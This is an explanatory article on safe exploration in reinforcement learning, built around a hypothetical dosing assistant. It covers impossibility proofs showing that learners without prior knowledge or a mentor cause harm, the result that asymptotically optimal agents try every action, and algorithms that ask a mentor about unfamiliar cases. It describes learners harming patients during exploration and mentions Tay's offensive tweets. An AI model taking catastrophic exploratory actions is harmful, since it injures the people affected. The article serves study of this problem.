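# Can a learning algorithm teach a model to avoid harm without any harmful trials?

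## What counts as a harmful trial, and why learning seems to need one

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, to control robots and to adjust the behaviour of language models. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that score well, without being given the right answers in advance. A bad move in a board game only loses points, but when an action can injure a person, the program learns that the action is harmful by taking it. Researchers call attempts to avoid this problem *safe exploration*. It is still an open question whether any learning method, existing or yet to be designed, could keep people from harm during learning as well as afterwards.

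### The learning loop, with a dosing assistant

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent (the learner) interacts with an environment (everything outside the learner). At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

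Suppose an assistant sets the dose of a medication for hospital patients. The state is the patient's chart, and the three actions are a low dose that does too little, a middle dose that works, and a high dose that kills. The designers set the reward at 0 for a patient who gets too little of the drug, +1 for a patient who gets better, and −1,000 for a patient who dies. For simplicity, all patients respond alike. The assistant starts with no information about which dose leads to which result. It keeps an estimate of the reward for each dose and corrects that estimate whenever a patient receives the dose.

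Making the penalty larger does not protect the first patient harmed, because the −1,000 enters the estimates only after someone has had the high dose. More generally, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that without prior knowledge, a model-free learner (one that estimates the worth of actions directly and builds no model of what they do) will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The similar action may be less harmful. A learner that has seen a slightly high dose make patients drowsy might extrapolate to the high dose without trying it, if something in its design makes nearby doses count as similar.

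If the assistant stays with the first dose that seems tolerable, it might give every patient too little forever. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) describes this flaw of purely greedy choice, in which the algorithm gets no data on the best action and so never discovers that it is best. Practical methods therefore explore, taking actions with uncertain results to learn from them.

The simplest way to explore is at random. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains the "epsilon-greedy" rule, under which the learner usually takes the action that looks best but takes a randomly selected other action in a fraction ε of cases. With ε = 0.1 and three doses, each of the two doses that currently look worse goes to 5% of patients. Every patient therefore faces at least a 5% chance of the fatal dose until the first death. The chance that the assistant has given the fatal dose at least once passes 50%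 by the fourteenth patient and 99% by the hundredth.

Optimistic exploration gets there faster. One common version gives each dose a score made of its estimated benefit plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \hat{q} + \sqrt{\frac{c \log n}{s}}$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the estimated benefit, $n$ the number of patients so far, $s$ the number who have had this dose, and $c$ a constant. For an untried dose $s$ is zero and the bonus has no upper bound, so the assistant tries every untried dose before repeating any. It will have killed someone by its third patient. Optimism is sensible when the worst result is a lost game. Trying every untried option first helps an algorithm learn quickly, but it also makes the algorithm dangerous here.

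Real harm is also rarely as clear-cut as in this example. Course slides from McGill University (2026) state the textbook result that the average of an action's observed rewards converges to its true value if the learner takes the action infinitely often. Suppose the high dose killed one patient in a hundred. There would be an even chance that it killed none of the first 69 patients, and one death would be far from enough to establish the true death rate.

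### What counts as harm, and where it falls

A harmful trial is an action a learner takes during training that harms someone in the world. The harm is irreparable if no later good behaviour can make up for it, as with the fatal dose. Some authors call irreparable harm, or something close to it, a "catastrophe". Saunders and colleagues let a human overseer decide which actions are catastrophic, namely those the overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, the overseer would let a learner car drive slowly but would not let it hit pedestrians.

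*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) counts a person as harmed by an action if they would have been better off under some default action. In the paper's example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, because half of the 40% whom treatment 1 doesn't cure recover anyway. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, whereas treatment 1 kills no one. A learner that sees only survival rates cannot distinguish the two treatments.

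For the dosing assistant, the choice of default decides whether too low a dose counts as harm. A patient on the low dose is no worse off than with no treatment, but worse off than with what a competent doctor would have prescribed. Richens and colleagues allow either default, depending on the purpose. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) criticizes their definition, using an example from tuberculosis treatment to show that comparing several treatments two at a time can produce a circle in which none comes out least harmful. This can make it hard to rank many doses by harm, but it is less of a problem for the fatal dose, which is harmful by either default.

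Where the harm occurs matters as much as how it is defined. An assistant that practises on simulated patients may "kill" thousands of them without hurting anyone. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about Atari games, where researchers do not care if their agents die millions of times. Simulated deaths are evidence of what a method would do to people only to the extent that the simulator resembles a hospital.

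Text is harder to classify because whether it does harm depends on where it goes. During training, a language model may write that a patient should have ten times the usual dose. That sentence harms nobody if it goes only to a scoring program and a log file, but it is a harmful trial if it goes to a nurse who follows it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that systems which only output recommendations usually have limited potential for harm, compared with systems that control something directly, such as an industrial process. But text can still do harm when people read it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Saunders and colleagues cite, posted thousands of offensive tweets to the public before the company withdrew it.

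### A safe result and a safe training run

The literature on safety often conflates two aims: a policy that behaves safely after training, and a training run in which nobody gets hurt. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, ask for both. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points to earlier work that achieves safe behavior after training but does not ensure safety during it.

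A learning algorithm can try harmful options often and still rarely recommend one at the end. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) simulated early-stage drug trials with six doses, 300 groups of three patients, and a 35% limit on the probability of a toxic reaction. Two of the doses exceeded the limit, at 45% and 60%. An optimistic method that explored only for effectiveness gave those two doses in about 45% of its allocations. It recommended one of them in only 3.2% of the repeated runs, because every method had to exclude doses it estimated to be too toxic from its final recommendation. The paper's safety-aware method reduced over-limit allocations to about 17%, and recommended an over-limit dose in 4.4% of runs. Someone who compared only the final recommendations would consider the two methods equally safe,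 or even prefer the first. The safety-aware method also still begins by giving each of the six doses once, including the two that exceed the limit.

Benchmarks can hide the difference in the same way. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the usual measures either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it. Some of this neglect is defensible. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers soft penalties appropriate for exploration in simulation, and reserves strict limits for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic. A penalty would be inadequate on a hospital ward, for example, because it would be applied only after a patient had died.

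Other researchers do aim to limit harm during training. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, wanted to keep a robot arm's expected damage under a limit at every step of learning, "not just at convergence". Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the current form of the requirement, which is that a learner may perform poorly for a while but must meet the safety condition in every episode.

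### How strong a promise

What "the safety condition" amounts to varies a good deal. Brunke and colleagues distinguish several strengths of guarantee. For the dosing assistant, let $c_k$ be 1 if patient $k$ gets the fatal dose and 0 otherwise. Three promises then look like this:

$$c_k \le 0 \;\text{ for every } k \qquad\quad \Pr(c_k \le 0) \ge p \;\text{ for every } k \qquad\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k\Big] \le d$$

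On the left, no patient ever gets the fatal dose. In the middle, each patient avoids it with probability at least $p$. On the right, the expected number of fatal doses is at most $d$, which can mathematically be set to two as well as to zero.

Under the middle promise, a death can still be likely over a long run. With $p = 0.999$ and a thousand independent patients, the chance that none of them dies can be as low as 37%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore discusses a condition on the entire run, which requires the system to stay within its safe states throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. A suitable limit on expected cost can imply this condition, but the two are not equivalent. In the dosing case, the probability of at least one death can never exceed the expected number of deaths, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 guarantees at least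 a 99% chance of no deaths. But a system with a 1% chance of a fault that kills fifty people, and no other risk of death, also has a 99% chance of no deaths, even though its expected number of deaths is 0.5.

Reinforcement learning research tends to use a budget. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes limits on expected cost as particularly common in the field, and notes that they give up strict guarantees for average or probabilistic ones. Wendl and colleagues, for example, prove that with high probability, expected cost stays below the budget in every episode. Their abstract calls this safety throughout learning, which is accurate in their sense of safety, but single harmful events can still occur within the budget. In the trials that Shen and colleagues simulate, the constraint permits toxic reactions in up to 35% of patients, which may be reasonable for cancer patients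 who have run out of other treatments.

Stronger safety guarantees require more prior knowledge. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods with soft constraints let the agent explore every action, safe or not, and their main advantage is that they need no explicit model, because the agent learns about safety from experience. On a hospital ward, the agent gets that experience from harmful trials.

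### The question as researchers posed it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems related to accidents. Amodei and colleagues asked how to ensure that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Their example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They noted that random and optimistic exploration have no mechanism for avoiding danger. They added that a more coherent exploration strategy could do more damage than random moves, because the agent can follow a bad plan for longer.

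They also thought that danger should often be predictable. In their half-joking example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or buy a book about tigers, and "a tiny bit of prior knowledge" is enough to see which is safer. A learner that starts with some knowledge of tigers doesn't have to discover everything through harmful trials, so the question to ask about any proposed method is where its knowledge of harm came from.

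A year later, Saunders and colleagues asked how a system can explore and learn without making a single mistake that harms humans or causes other serious damage. This is stricter than the 2016 wording, which weighs harm against the value of exploration and so could allow some harm for a large enough gain. In experiments on Atari games, they had a human overseer block dangerous moves, and they said this was the only way at the time to prevent all catastrophes with model-free learners.

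The human overseer is one substitute for a harmful trial among several. For the dosing assistant the candidates are:

- a known rule, such as a maximum dose that the designers write into the software;
- a safe baseline policy, such as a cautious dosing schedule already known to keep harm below the limit;
- a mentor, meaning a doctor or another system that the assistant can ask which dose to give;
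- recorded data, such as the files of past patients, which the assistant can study without treating anyone;
- a simulator or a learned model of patients, in which overdoses kill nobody;
- written knowledge, such as a pharmacology textbook, which is the counterpart of the tiger book.

Each of these substitutes has limits that its users knew early on. Amodei and colleagues accepted hard-coded rules where only a few things can go wrong and the designers can list them all, but doubted that such rules would work for a power grid. They also expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators are imperfect. Several of the substitutes may also rely on information from earlier harm. If the files show that the high dose is fatal, somebody received it. But a learner that has none of these substitutes and must choose between two untried doses, one of them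 fatal, can only guess.

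## Proofs that no algorithm can do it unaided

The choice between two untried doses, one of them fatal, is an instance of a standard example in learning theory. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The learner cannot undo its choice, and nothing it can observe beforehand tells the two actions apart. Other impossibility proofs give the learner something extra, such as a mentor or the option of doing nothing, and show how much of the difficulty remains.

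### Heaven or Hell

Suppose two hospitals stock the same two unlabelled drugs, A and B. In one hospital, A cures every patient and B kills every patient; in the other, the effects are reversed. A dosing assistant with no information about which hospital it is in will give its first patient drug A with the same probability $p$ in both. The chance that this patient dies is $1-p$ in the first hospital and $p$ in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly 1/2 in both hospitals, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower risk.

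The argument covers algorithms that nobody has designed yet, however much computing power they use, because it relies only on the fact that a learner with the same information in two places will choose with the same probabilities in both. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows more generally that if a person privately picks one of two goals, and every channel open to the machine carries the same data either way, no amount of computation can guarantee the right answer without information from that person.

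A learner that faces ten such choices, each set by its own coin toss, survives them all with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. This assumes the choices are independent. If the same drug is lethal every time, a learner that survives the first choice knows which drug to avoid in the other nine, so its chance of surviving all ten stays at 1/2.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives an early version of this example, in which a system's first output sends it to heaven or hell. It concludes that no single system can do well both when a given output leads to heaven and when the same output leads to hell. It then proposes counting the wrong choice as one error instead of as the loss of all later reward, on the grounds that nobody deserves much blame for a decision made with too little information. That is a reasonable way to compare algorithms,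 but it doesn't help a patient harmed by the wrong choice. Plaut and colleagues point out that under this kind of scoring, an agent that enters Hell counts as a success, since all its later actions are equally good.

Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Either someone regularly resets the learner to its starting point, or the environment is *ergodic*, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that some classes of environment allow no policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in the class. Such a policy does exist for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. A hospital in which patients can die is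 not ergodic. Plaut and colleagues name two other ways to avoid the problem, which are to give the learner prior knowledge or to let it ask for help.

### A mentor who gets too few questions

The Heaven or Hell problem gives the learner no similar cases to learn from. Real dosing is easier because patients with nearly the same blood values usually need the same treatment, and because the assistant can ask a doctor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) includes both advantages in its model, but still proves that in general a learner must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe.

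At each step $t$ of their model, the learner sees a situation $x_t$. It either picks an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. The payoff $\mu(x,y)$ is a number between 0 and 1, namely the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, which in this paper means any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's:

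$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Regret near 0 means the learner is about as safe as the mentor, and regret near 1 means the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

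The resemblance between patients enters as an assumption called *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

So if the mentor has said what to do for patient $x'$, using the same answer for patient $x$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between them. The added risk is small when the patients are similar and can grow as they differ more.

Theorem 4.1 shows that if the share of steps on which a learner asks a question falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as $T$ grows. This holds even if the learner knows $L$ and the full list of situations in advance, and even if the situations arrive uniformly at random.

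The proof constructs a world in which this happens. Let the situation be a single blood value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let there be two drugs. Cut the range of blood values into $f$ equal sections, and toss a coin for each section $j$ to decide which drug, $a_j$, is right there. With $m_j$ as the midpoint of the section, the payoffs are:

$$\mu(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = a_j \\[4pt] 1 - L\left(\dfrac{1}{2f} - |m_j - x|\right) & \text{if } y \ne a_j \end{cases}$$

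The right drug is safe throughout a section, while the wrong drug's risk peaks at $L/2f$ in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Since both drugs are safe at the edges, the right drug can change from one section to the next without breaking the similarity assumption. The learner therefore can't use the mentor's answer in one section to infer the right drug in the next.

The proof now depends on $f$, the number of sections. If there are no more sections than questions, the learner might ask once in each section and know everything. If there are as many sections as steps, a wrong choice is so mild that a learner that is wrong every time still survives with a probability of at least about $e^{-L/2}$, or 61% when $L=1$. If the number of sections is between these two, the learner never asks a question in most sections, and its mistakes still add up. The proof therefore sets $f$ at the geometric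 mean of the number of questions and the number of steps, which always lies between them.

Take a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L=1$. Even if every question falls in a different section, 9,000 sections get none. About 900,000 patients fall in those sections, and the assistant has to guess for them. It is wrong for about 450,000. The risk from a wrong drug runs from 0 at the edge of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, and averages 1 in 40,000. The expected risks add up to 11.25, so the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe is about

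$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} = e^{-11.25} \approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

The mentor would have treated the same million patients without a catastrophe. No single guess was very dangerous, and anyone watching the assistant for a day would probably have seen nothing go wrong.

That figure estimates a typical run in such a world. The inequality that Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove is much looser, because the proof only needs its limit as $T$ goes to infinity. For these numbers, it puts the survival chance below about 50%. The proof uses the same idea. In a section without questions, the learner's choices are independent of the coin toss, so its more frequent choice there is wrong with probability 1/2. With high probability, that choice is wrong in at least a quarter of the sections without questions. Roughly half of all situations fall close enough to a midpoint for a wrong choice to carry a risk of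 at least $L/4f$. Multiplying the payoffs together gives a bound that shrinks to zero. Because this bound applies to the average over all patterns of coin tosses, at least one pattern must be as bad or worse, and that pattern is the worst case in the theorem.

The world in this proof changes with the length of the run, which limits how far the theorem applies to any one hospital. In a hospital with 10,000 fixed sections, an assistant that knew where the sections began could ask 10,000 questions and then be safe for good, and those questions would be a vanishing share of the steps in a long enough run. The proof therefore divides the range more finely as $T$ increases, so that the mentor's policy contains more and more separate facts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that their construction needs this unlimited complexity, and the same paper presents an algorithm that succeeds when the mentor's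 policy comes from a suitably limited class. The theorem rules out a single learner that asks ever more rarely and stays safe whatever the mentor's policy is.

### When the learner may do nothing

The learners so far have had to either act or ask a mentor. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) remove the mentor and let the learner abstain instead. At each step, the learner sees a situation $x$ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

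In the model, committing is known from the outset to do good in one fully familiar situation, the origin. The distance $\|x\|$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For a dosing assistant, the origin would be the textbook patient, and abstaining would mean leaving the case to a doctor.

The first impossibility theorem shows the need for caution. Suppose situations are drawn independently from a distribution in which the average distance from the origin is infinite. Then there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret. Regret is the reward the best choices would have received minus the reward the learner received. To prove this, let the reward be $1 - L\|x\|$ for committing and 0 for abstaining. Committing on the first step then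 loses at least $L\|x_1\| - 1$ relative to abstaining, which is infinite on average.

An average can be infinite even if extreme cases are rare. Suppose half of all patients are at distance 2 from the textbook case, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, and there are infinitely many groups, so the average is infinite. Most first patients would come to little harm, but a very few would lose an enormous amount. If no patient could be further than 10 from the textbook case, the expected loss would be finite and the theorem would not apply, though a finite loss could still be a death.

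The theorem therefore concerns algorithms that act first, regardless of how unfamiliar the case looks. Optimistic exploration is one example, since it tries every option at least once. Liaw and Plaut note that the proof also works, with small changes, for algorithms that initially commit with some constant probability or wait a fixed number of rounds before committing.

Caution has limits too, and the second theorem concerns a learner for whom every situation is unfamiliar. Let all situations lie at distance $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is also the number of steps. No algorithm can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. The proof compares two worlds:

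$$r^{+}(x,1) = 1 \qquad\qquad r^{-}(x,1) = 1 - L\|x\|$$

In the first world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In the second, it gives 1 at the origin and $1-LT$ at the distance where all the situations lie, which is a heavy loss when $T$ is large. The reward for the textbook patient is the same in both worlds, and both satisfy the limit on how fast rewards can change.

Since abstaining reveals nothing, the learner has the same information in both worlds until it commits for the first time. The probability $q$ that it ever commits must therefore be the same in both. In the harmful world it loses at least $LT-1$ if it commits, so its expected regret there is at least $q(LT-1)$. In the harmless world it misses a reward of 1 at every step if it never commits, so its expected regret there is at least $(1-q)T$. Lowering one of these raises the other. With $L=1$ and $T=1{,}000$ the two are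 999$q$ and 1,000$(1-q)$, and the larger is never below about 500. (The last line of the published proof multiplies by the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which can be zero. The result is still correct, because the two probabilities add up to 1.)

This theorem shows that a learner cannot be both safe and useful when neither the past nor the present offers any evidence about the new cases. It does not imply that somebody must get hurt, because a learner that always abstains is useless but harms nobody in either world. Liaw and Plaut say that the learner has no better choice than abstaining when everything is this unfamiliar. But the safety of abstaining is itself an assumption. If a patient is dying and no doctor is available, doing nothing may count as harm, and the choice of default matters again.

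### Learners that must end up optimal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study a learner with neither a mentor nor a safe default. There is no limit on how long it may make mistakes, but it must eventually behave as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. This standard is hard to meet because it applies in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and the learner gets no resets.

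Let $V$ be the value of a policy, meaning its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. A learner with policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, for every computable environment $\nu$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\Big] = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

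where $V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy. Both values start from the learner's actual history. A learner in a trap therefore counts as optimal once it does as well as anything could from inside the trap.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. This is called the No Heaven assumption. Perfect rewards may occur, even infinitely often, but the learner can't reach a situation in which nearly perfect rewards continue forever.

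Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues first prove their "Try Everything" lemma. For any computable plan of action, any number of steps $m$, and any recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up, a strongly asymptotically optimal learner will, with probability 1, follow that plan for $m$ steps from that kind of situation infinitely many times.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner gives the fatal dose 17 times and never again. Consider a second, computable world that behaves exactly like the real one until the eighteenth fatal dose, after which every reward is perfect forever. The learner never gives that dose, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world, it keeps passing up a value of 1, while its own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. It is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the claim that it eventually becomes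 optimal in every computable world.

The main theorem is that, for any event $E$, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or $E$ becomes inaccessible. $E$ stays accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would bring $E$ about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. If $E$ stays accessible, the learner tries that plan infinitely often, and the chance that $E$ has still not happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

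Cohen and colleagues take $E$ to be the destruction of the learner. Their paper's title refers to the two possible outcomes, in which the learner ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself. But the theorem holds for any event, so $E$ could equally be the death of a patient. The theorem also allows $E$ to become inaccessible instead of happening, so a hospital could prevent the death by removing the lethal dose from the pharmacy before the assistant ever gave it, but somebody would have to know that the dose was lethal.

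For learners that only have to be optimal on average over time, a version of the theorem shows that an event either happens or regularly becomes inaccessible. The theorems apply to at least one known algorithm, Inq. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had already described Inq and proved that it meets the stronger standard, provided that it does not become increasingly farsighted. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. By the later theorem, this curiosity eventually leads it to try everything.

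The argument's weak point is that it demands optimality in every computable environment, including ones where taking a normally fatal dose for the eighteenth time brings an immense reward. No sensible person lives by such a standard. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. He did not jump, and accepted that he might be missing something wonderful.

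A learner can do the same if it weighs possibilities by how likely they are. The 2020 paper gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance at the start that the date never comes. The learner should try the uncertain action once at the very beginning, because this raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the action gives nothing at step 100, the learner is about 99% sure that it never will give a reward. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the learner should stop exploring.

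AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments, gives more weight to simpler ones, and maximises expected reward, can behave this way. It is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues call its willingness to stop exploring reasonable in view of their result. But that willingness does not guarantee safety. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI may avoid traps or head straight into them, depending on its initial beliefs. They conclude that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some outside guidance.

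### Whether real learners escape the proofs

The deaths in these proofs are hypothetical. Unlike most evidence, the proofs cover every algorithm of the stated kind, including future ones, but only under their own assumptions. They are also worst-case results. One world in which the learner fails is enough to show that no guarantee exists, and that world may look nothing like a hospital. In real hospitals, doses come in order of strength, many poisons cause milder symptoms before they kill, and the right treatment rarely switches back and forth 10,000 times across the range of a blood test. A learner could do well in every existing hospital and still have no guarantee of the kind these theorems rule out.

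Another possible way around these proofs is to confine the trials to a laboratory, where every error is recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept that this would satisfy the usual assumptions during training, but argue that a sufficiently general system will encounter new situations once it is in use. How far this argument applies depends on the task. A machine that fills one kind of capsule may never encounter anything new, but an assistant that treats any patient who arrives certainly will.

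A more basic objection is that real learners start with some knowledge. A dosing assistant could begin with the contents of a pharmacology textbook, which would let it distinguish the two unlabelled drugs. This objection is correct, and the proofs do not cover such an assistant. But the assistant's knowledge is then what protects the patient. If the textbook had the two labels swapped, the same algorithm would confidently give the first patient the lethal drug.

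The same dispute has gone on for decades over the "no free lunch" theorems, which are impossibility results about learning from examples. Many readers take them to show that no learning algorithm is better justified than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) replies that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses assumptions about the problem. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to its model, because it does as well as the model allows. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no model is justified in every possible world. A safety guarantee can therefore be correctly proved and still fail if the assumptions someone put into it are wrong.

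Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that an algorithm doesn't need knowledge of its particular field, because a general preference for simple explanations is enough for success in all interesting problem domains. If they are right, a learner might need much less specific instruction about danger than expected. For example, a learner that prefers simple explanations could conclude firmly from a few records of falling objects that jumping off a roof is a bad idea.

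A preference for simpler hypotheses would not help with the unlabelled drugs, however, because "A cures and B kills" and "B cures and A kills" are equally simple. Such a preference can help a learner infer a lot from limited evidence, but the learner needs some evidence to begin with. Lattimore and Hutter's new algorithm is also for offline classification, where the learner studies a fixed set of examples and its mistakes harm nobody.

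*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* counts any help a learner gets, whether people provide it when they design the learner, while they train it or once it is in use. By this definition, an assistant with a textbook built in is not unaided, even if its engineer calls the whole system the algorithm. The engineer's view is reasonable in practice, because an assistant that never harms a patient is just as useful wherever its safety comes from, and the proofs don't rule out such an assistant. But its safety extends only to the drugs and patients on which the textbook is right.

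The missing knowledge can be as little as a single bit, as in the two hospitals, where a label on the bottle could supply it. The proofs do not require that this bit come from a person, or that anyone be harmed to obtain it. A chemist might have worked it out from the drug's structure, or it might have been learned only after someone died.

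## Proofs that harm can be avoided by asking or abstaining

A learner can provably keep harm rare while it learns if it can ask someone for a decisive fact it lacks and can tell when a new case resembles earlier ones. The patients in these proofs are hypothetical. In most of the proofs, the learner gets its knowledge of harm from a mentor. The last algorithm below has no mentor and learns what is harmful by causing some harm.

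### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

The paper that proves near-certain catastrophe for learners who ask too few questions also contains an algorithm for easier conditions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell combine a running guess about the mentor's policy with a check on whether the present case is familiar enough to act on that guess. For a dosing assistant choosing between two drugs, it works like this:

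1. Before the first patient, the designers supply a class of policies that contains the doctor's. The class may be infinite, so the assistant replaces it with a finite list that approximates every member closely. Each policy on the list starts with a weight of 1, and the record of past cases starts empty.
2. When a patient arrives, the assistant asks the doctor with a small fixed probability $p$, however familiar the patient looks. It then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer, and for this patient it adopts a policy that agrees.
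3. If it did not ask, it picks a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This way of learning from weighted candidates is the *Hedge* method.
4. The chosen policy proposes a drug. The assistant looks in its record for patients to whom the doctor gave that same drug, and measures how far the present patient is from the nearest of them.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the assistant asks the doctor, follows the answer and adds the case to its record. Otherwise it gives the proposed drug.

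The random questions limit how often the assistant departs from what the doctor would do, and the distance check limits the damage each time it does. The check compares the current patient only with patients who got the proposed drug, because a similar patient's good result on drug A is no evidence that drug B is safe.

The check relies on local generalization, the assumption from the impossibility proof that copying the doctor's treatment of another patient adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two patients. The assistant doesn't need to know $L$, but it must measure distances correctly.

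Sharp cut-offs in medicine seem to be a problem for this assumption. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good encoding would place the two spots far apart. They are right, but whoever designs the encoding would have to know about the jump. Without the assumption, any departure from the mentor could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this is impossible even for some simple classes of policy.

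The class must also not be too flexible. *VC dimension* measures flexibility as the largest number of patients for whom the class can match every possible assignment of the two drugs. For example, the class of policies that give drug B above some blood value and drug A below it has VC dimension 1. These policies can give either drug to a single patient, but with two patients, none of them gives B to the one with the lower value and A to the one with the higher. A finite VC dimension is enough if patients arrive with enough randomness that no narrow range of values is vastly overrepresented.

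If an adversary can choose each patient, the theorem needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even when the learner is shown the right answer after every guess. The cut-off policies fail this test because the adversary can always pick a patient halfway between those known to need A and those known to need B, and make the learner's guess wrong. The worlds in the impossibility proof fail both tests because they contain more and more sections, each with an independent choice.

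### What the rates mean for a hospital

Let $T$ be the number of patients and $n$ the number of measurements that describe each one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is

$$\text{regret} \sim T^{-1/(2n+1)} \qquad\qquad \text{questions} \sim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

Regret is again the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, minus the learner's.

With a million patients and a single blood value for each, the assistant asks about a random 10% of patients (100,000 questions) and uses a distance threshold of 1/10,000. It departs from the doctor's choice about 100 times. When $L=1$, each departure adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, so the regret is about 0.01.

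With ten blood values, the assistant asks about 720,000 questions, and the regret can still be 0.52. It makes only about two mistakes, but the threshold has risen to 0.27, so a patient who counts as familiar may be quite unlike anyone in the record. An assistant that refers 72% of its patients to a doctor and may still add a 52% risk of catastrophe would not be worth having. The omitted logarithm alone is about 14 for a million patients. Including it would raise the regret in the earlier example to 0.14 and the regret here above 1, at which point the bound guarantees nothing.

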